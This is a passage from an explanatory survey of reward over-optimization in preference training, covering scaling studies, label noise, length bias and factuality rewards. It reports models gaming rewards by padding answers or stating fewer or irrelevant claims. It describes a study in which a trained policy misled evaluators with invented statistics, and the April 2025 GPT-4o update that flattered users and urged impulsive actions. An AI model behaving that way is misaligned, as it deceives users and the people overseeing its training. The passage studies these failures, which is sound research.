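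The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the winner, so these training labels contained no mistakes. Over-optimization therefore doesn't require noisy labels, because a small reward model trained on limited data makes enough errors to cause it. The decline also can't come from the simple bell-curve errors described above, since quality would never fall under those.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference. Larger policies gained less from the reward model but didn't over-optimize faster.

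At any given amount of drift, the gold score was about the same with or without the drift penalty, so adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings. Drift is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning caused far more drift than best-of-n for the same improvement.

Training a policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve relating drift to quality in reinforcement learning also describes these policies, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and quality but didn't stop quality from declining.

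The 2022 experiments left open how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted drift, $\sigma$ the spread of quality among answers, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the rest. At best, a policy can pick the best relevant answer among those compared, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. The formula also implies that developers should increase the permitted drift only in proportion to the logarithm of $M$, because drift beyond that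 gains nothing and risks over-optimization.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons. The peak gain grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. Fits using $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ were much worse, but for the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. On the fitted curve, doubling the comparisons from 20,000 to 40,000 adds only about a tenth of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000.

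That figure may not hold for a dataset like WebGPT's. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per question, so their 20,000 comparisons cover fewer than 70 questions, while WebGPT's cover thousands. They also simulated the best policy by reweighting existing answers instead of training one, and the study had no human participants.

### Adding noise to the labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) directly tested how wrong labels affect the policy. The researchers used a gold reward model as the source of correct labels, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained a small policy with DPO to summarize Reddit posts or reply in conversations. They measured quality as the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's response above the starting policy's.

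When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, each 10-percentage-point increase in wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong, but made the policy worse when all labels were random.

WebGPT's estimated error rate of 16% is in the range where noise does limited harm, but this is reassuring only if WebGPT's errors are like those in the experiment. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested purely random label reversals, reversals that were more common on close pairs, and random errors in the scores behind the labels. All three did similar damage, but none favoured a particular kind of answer across the whole dataset. A bias towards long or confident-sounding answers would affect the policy differently, even if it changed the same number of labels.

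A stronger drift penalty didn't protect the policy from noise, and it sometimes made results on the summaries worse. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, also hurt results at higher settings. Removing low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise.

Aouad and colleagues also repeated their experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's ranking. The achievable gain still grew with more data, along nearly the same curve as before. They generated the noise with the Bradley–Terry formula, which mostly reverses pairs of answers close in quality, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

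### Longer answers

Many human labels favor longer answers, and policies quickly learn to write them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

| Preference data | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
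|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's comparisons | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange votes | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| Machine-made dialogue pairs | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The Stack Exchange policy had less room to grow because its answers were already close to the maximum length. The 2% share for WebGPT is approximate because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the drift penalty, answers averaged only 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%, but the total reward gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20.

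They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT's questions, simulated annotators built from OpenAI models preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on human preferences. With 500 test questions, that difference is within sampling error.

The simulated annotators may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer texts (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Removing the drift penalty also made answers longer but less successful. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely write, so the policy has to reach the target by adding description.

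Most of the problem came from the reward model. Trained on WebGPT's comparisons, it picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. When the team rebalanced the training pairs so that longer answers had no advantage, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This small model had learned little from WebGPT's labels besides length, though a larger one might have learned more.

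Changes to the reinforcement learning step, such as penalizing length or leaving out long answers, reduced the growth in answer length or made training fail. Answers still became longer than the starting model's in every successful run.

### Convincing wrong answers

A policy that learns to make false answers more persuasive is harder to catch than one that learns to write overly long answers, because the false answers can persuade the people checking them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect on QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy, a small Llama 2 model, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The study used two reward models, one trained on the judgments of people who evaluated such arguments without a time limit and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

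Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each of the policy's answers was right. They approved its answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often after it was trained, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions that the policy got wrong before and after training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. Evaluators used the full three minutes before and after training, so they hadn't become careless. The policy's early arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent, and some included invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative.

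In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found two serious problems that left the policy no way to earn a higher reward by being correct. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The training software also cut the passages so short that for 86% to 88% of questions the policy didn't have enough text to determine the answer.

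Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model, a newer policy and full passages for both models. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to cutting and omitting passages but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. They tested only one of the original experiment's three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they can't say whether the improved policy's remaining mistakes were also more convincing.

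Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they had withheld the passage on purpose because real annotators don't have time to check long sources. They added that many companies' training software shortens texts in the same way.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary preference training produces this effect. But the reply is partly right about long-form answers, because annotators often judge their claims without looking anything up. The reward then can't distinguish a true claim from a plausible false one, and the original experiment is evidence of what a policy may learn from such a reward. WebGPT's references and HelpSteer3's advice to use a search engine both give annotators a way to check claims, which the faulty setup lacked.

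### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings contributed to the best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model became "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

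The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI considers these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It described this explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish a test of each change on its own, so how much the user ratings contributed is unknown.

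The checks before release failed for a related reason. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them tested for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. The trial measured success partly by the same thumbs-up ratings that had served as a reward in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

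OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels before the user has acted on it. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, and to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### Rewards for long answers since 2025

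Many developers now use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers that score above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely. This suits preference scores, which are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same question. The method was developed for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Explanations can't be checked this way, so they need another source of reward.

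*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* compared several reward signals on ELI5 and two other sets of long answers. PrefBERT, the paper's own evaluator, has only 150 million parameters and was trained on about 19,000 answers rated for quality from 1 to 5. GRM, the alternative trained on preference pairs, is about 20 times larger. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers to ELI5 questions.

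| Reward for training a 3-billion-parameter policy | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.90 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.66 |
| BERTScore | 3.79 |
| PrefBERT | 4.09 |
| GRM | 4.29 |

Training with word overlap as the reward made the policy worse than no training. On ELI5, the policy trained with GRM was rated higher than the one trained with PrefBERT, but human readers found its answers long and wordy. According to the paper, GPT-4's preference for long answers may have inflated the rating. Across all three datasets, the two policies' ratings were nearly equal, at 3.98 and 3.99. However, PrefBERT needs a reference answer, so it can't score answers to questions that nobody has answered yet.

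Other researchers reward factual accuracy directly rather than relying on human preferences to favor it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore to split each answer into claims and check them against web search results. Rewarding only the share of correct claims led the policy to make fewer claims, because an answer with one claim, if correct, scores as high as an answer with fifty correct claims. Adding a reward for the number of correct claims led it to include correct but irrelevant ones. When asked who Leon Wildes was, for example, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

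Their final reward has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1 + F) + \mu \cdot [\text{better than the starting model's answer}]$$

$F$ is the number of correct claims and $T$ the total number. The bracket is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. An answer with 10 claims, all correct, scores 1.15 on the first two terms, while one with 36 correct claims out of 40 scores 1.24. Training would therefore favor the longer answer, which has 26 more correct claims but also four false ones. That trade-off may suit a general overview but not advice about medicines.

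On six tests, the trained model's share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more correct facts. A language model judged the answers at least as helpful as before. Training and testing both used VeriScore, so claims that it wrongly accepts would have counted as successes in both.

Checking every claim during training is slow. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and the team rebuilt it to take less than five seconds. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches by scoring answers with a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a reward model trained to recognize true claims. *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) uses the three-part reward as one of two standard baselines. The other baseline compares each answer with retrieved documents and gives it a single pass or fail.

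Human preferences have become one signal among several. OpenAI said its rewards take into account correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. Lambert still recommends preference data in his textbook for qualities that are hard to measure, and Cox's 2026 reports on OpenAI's contractors show that companies are still paying for it.
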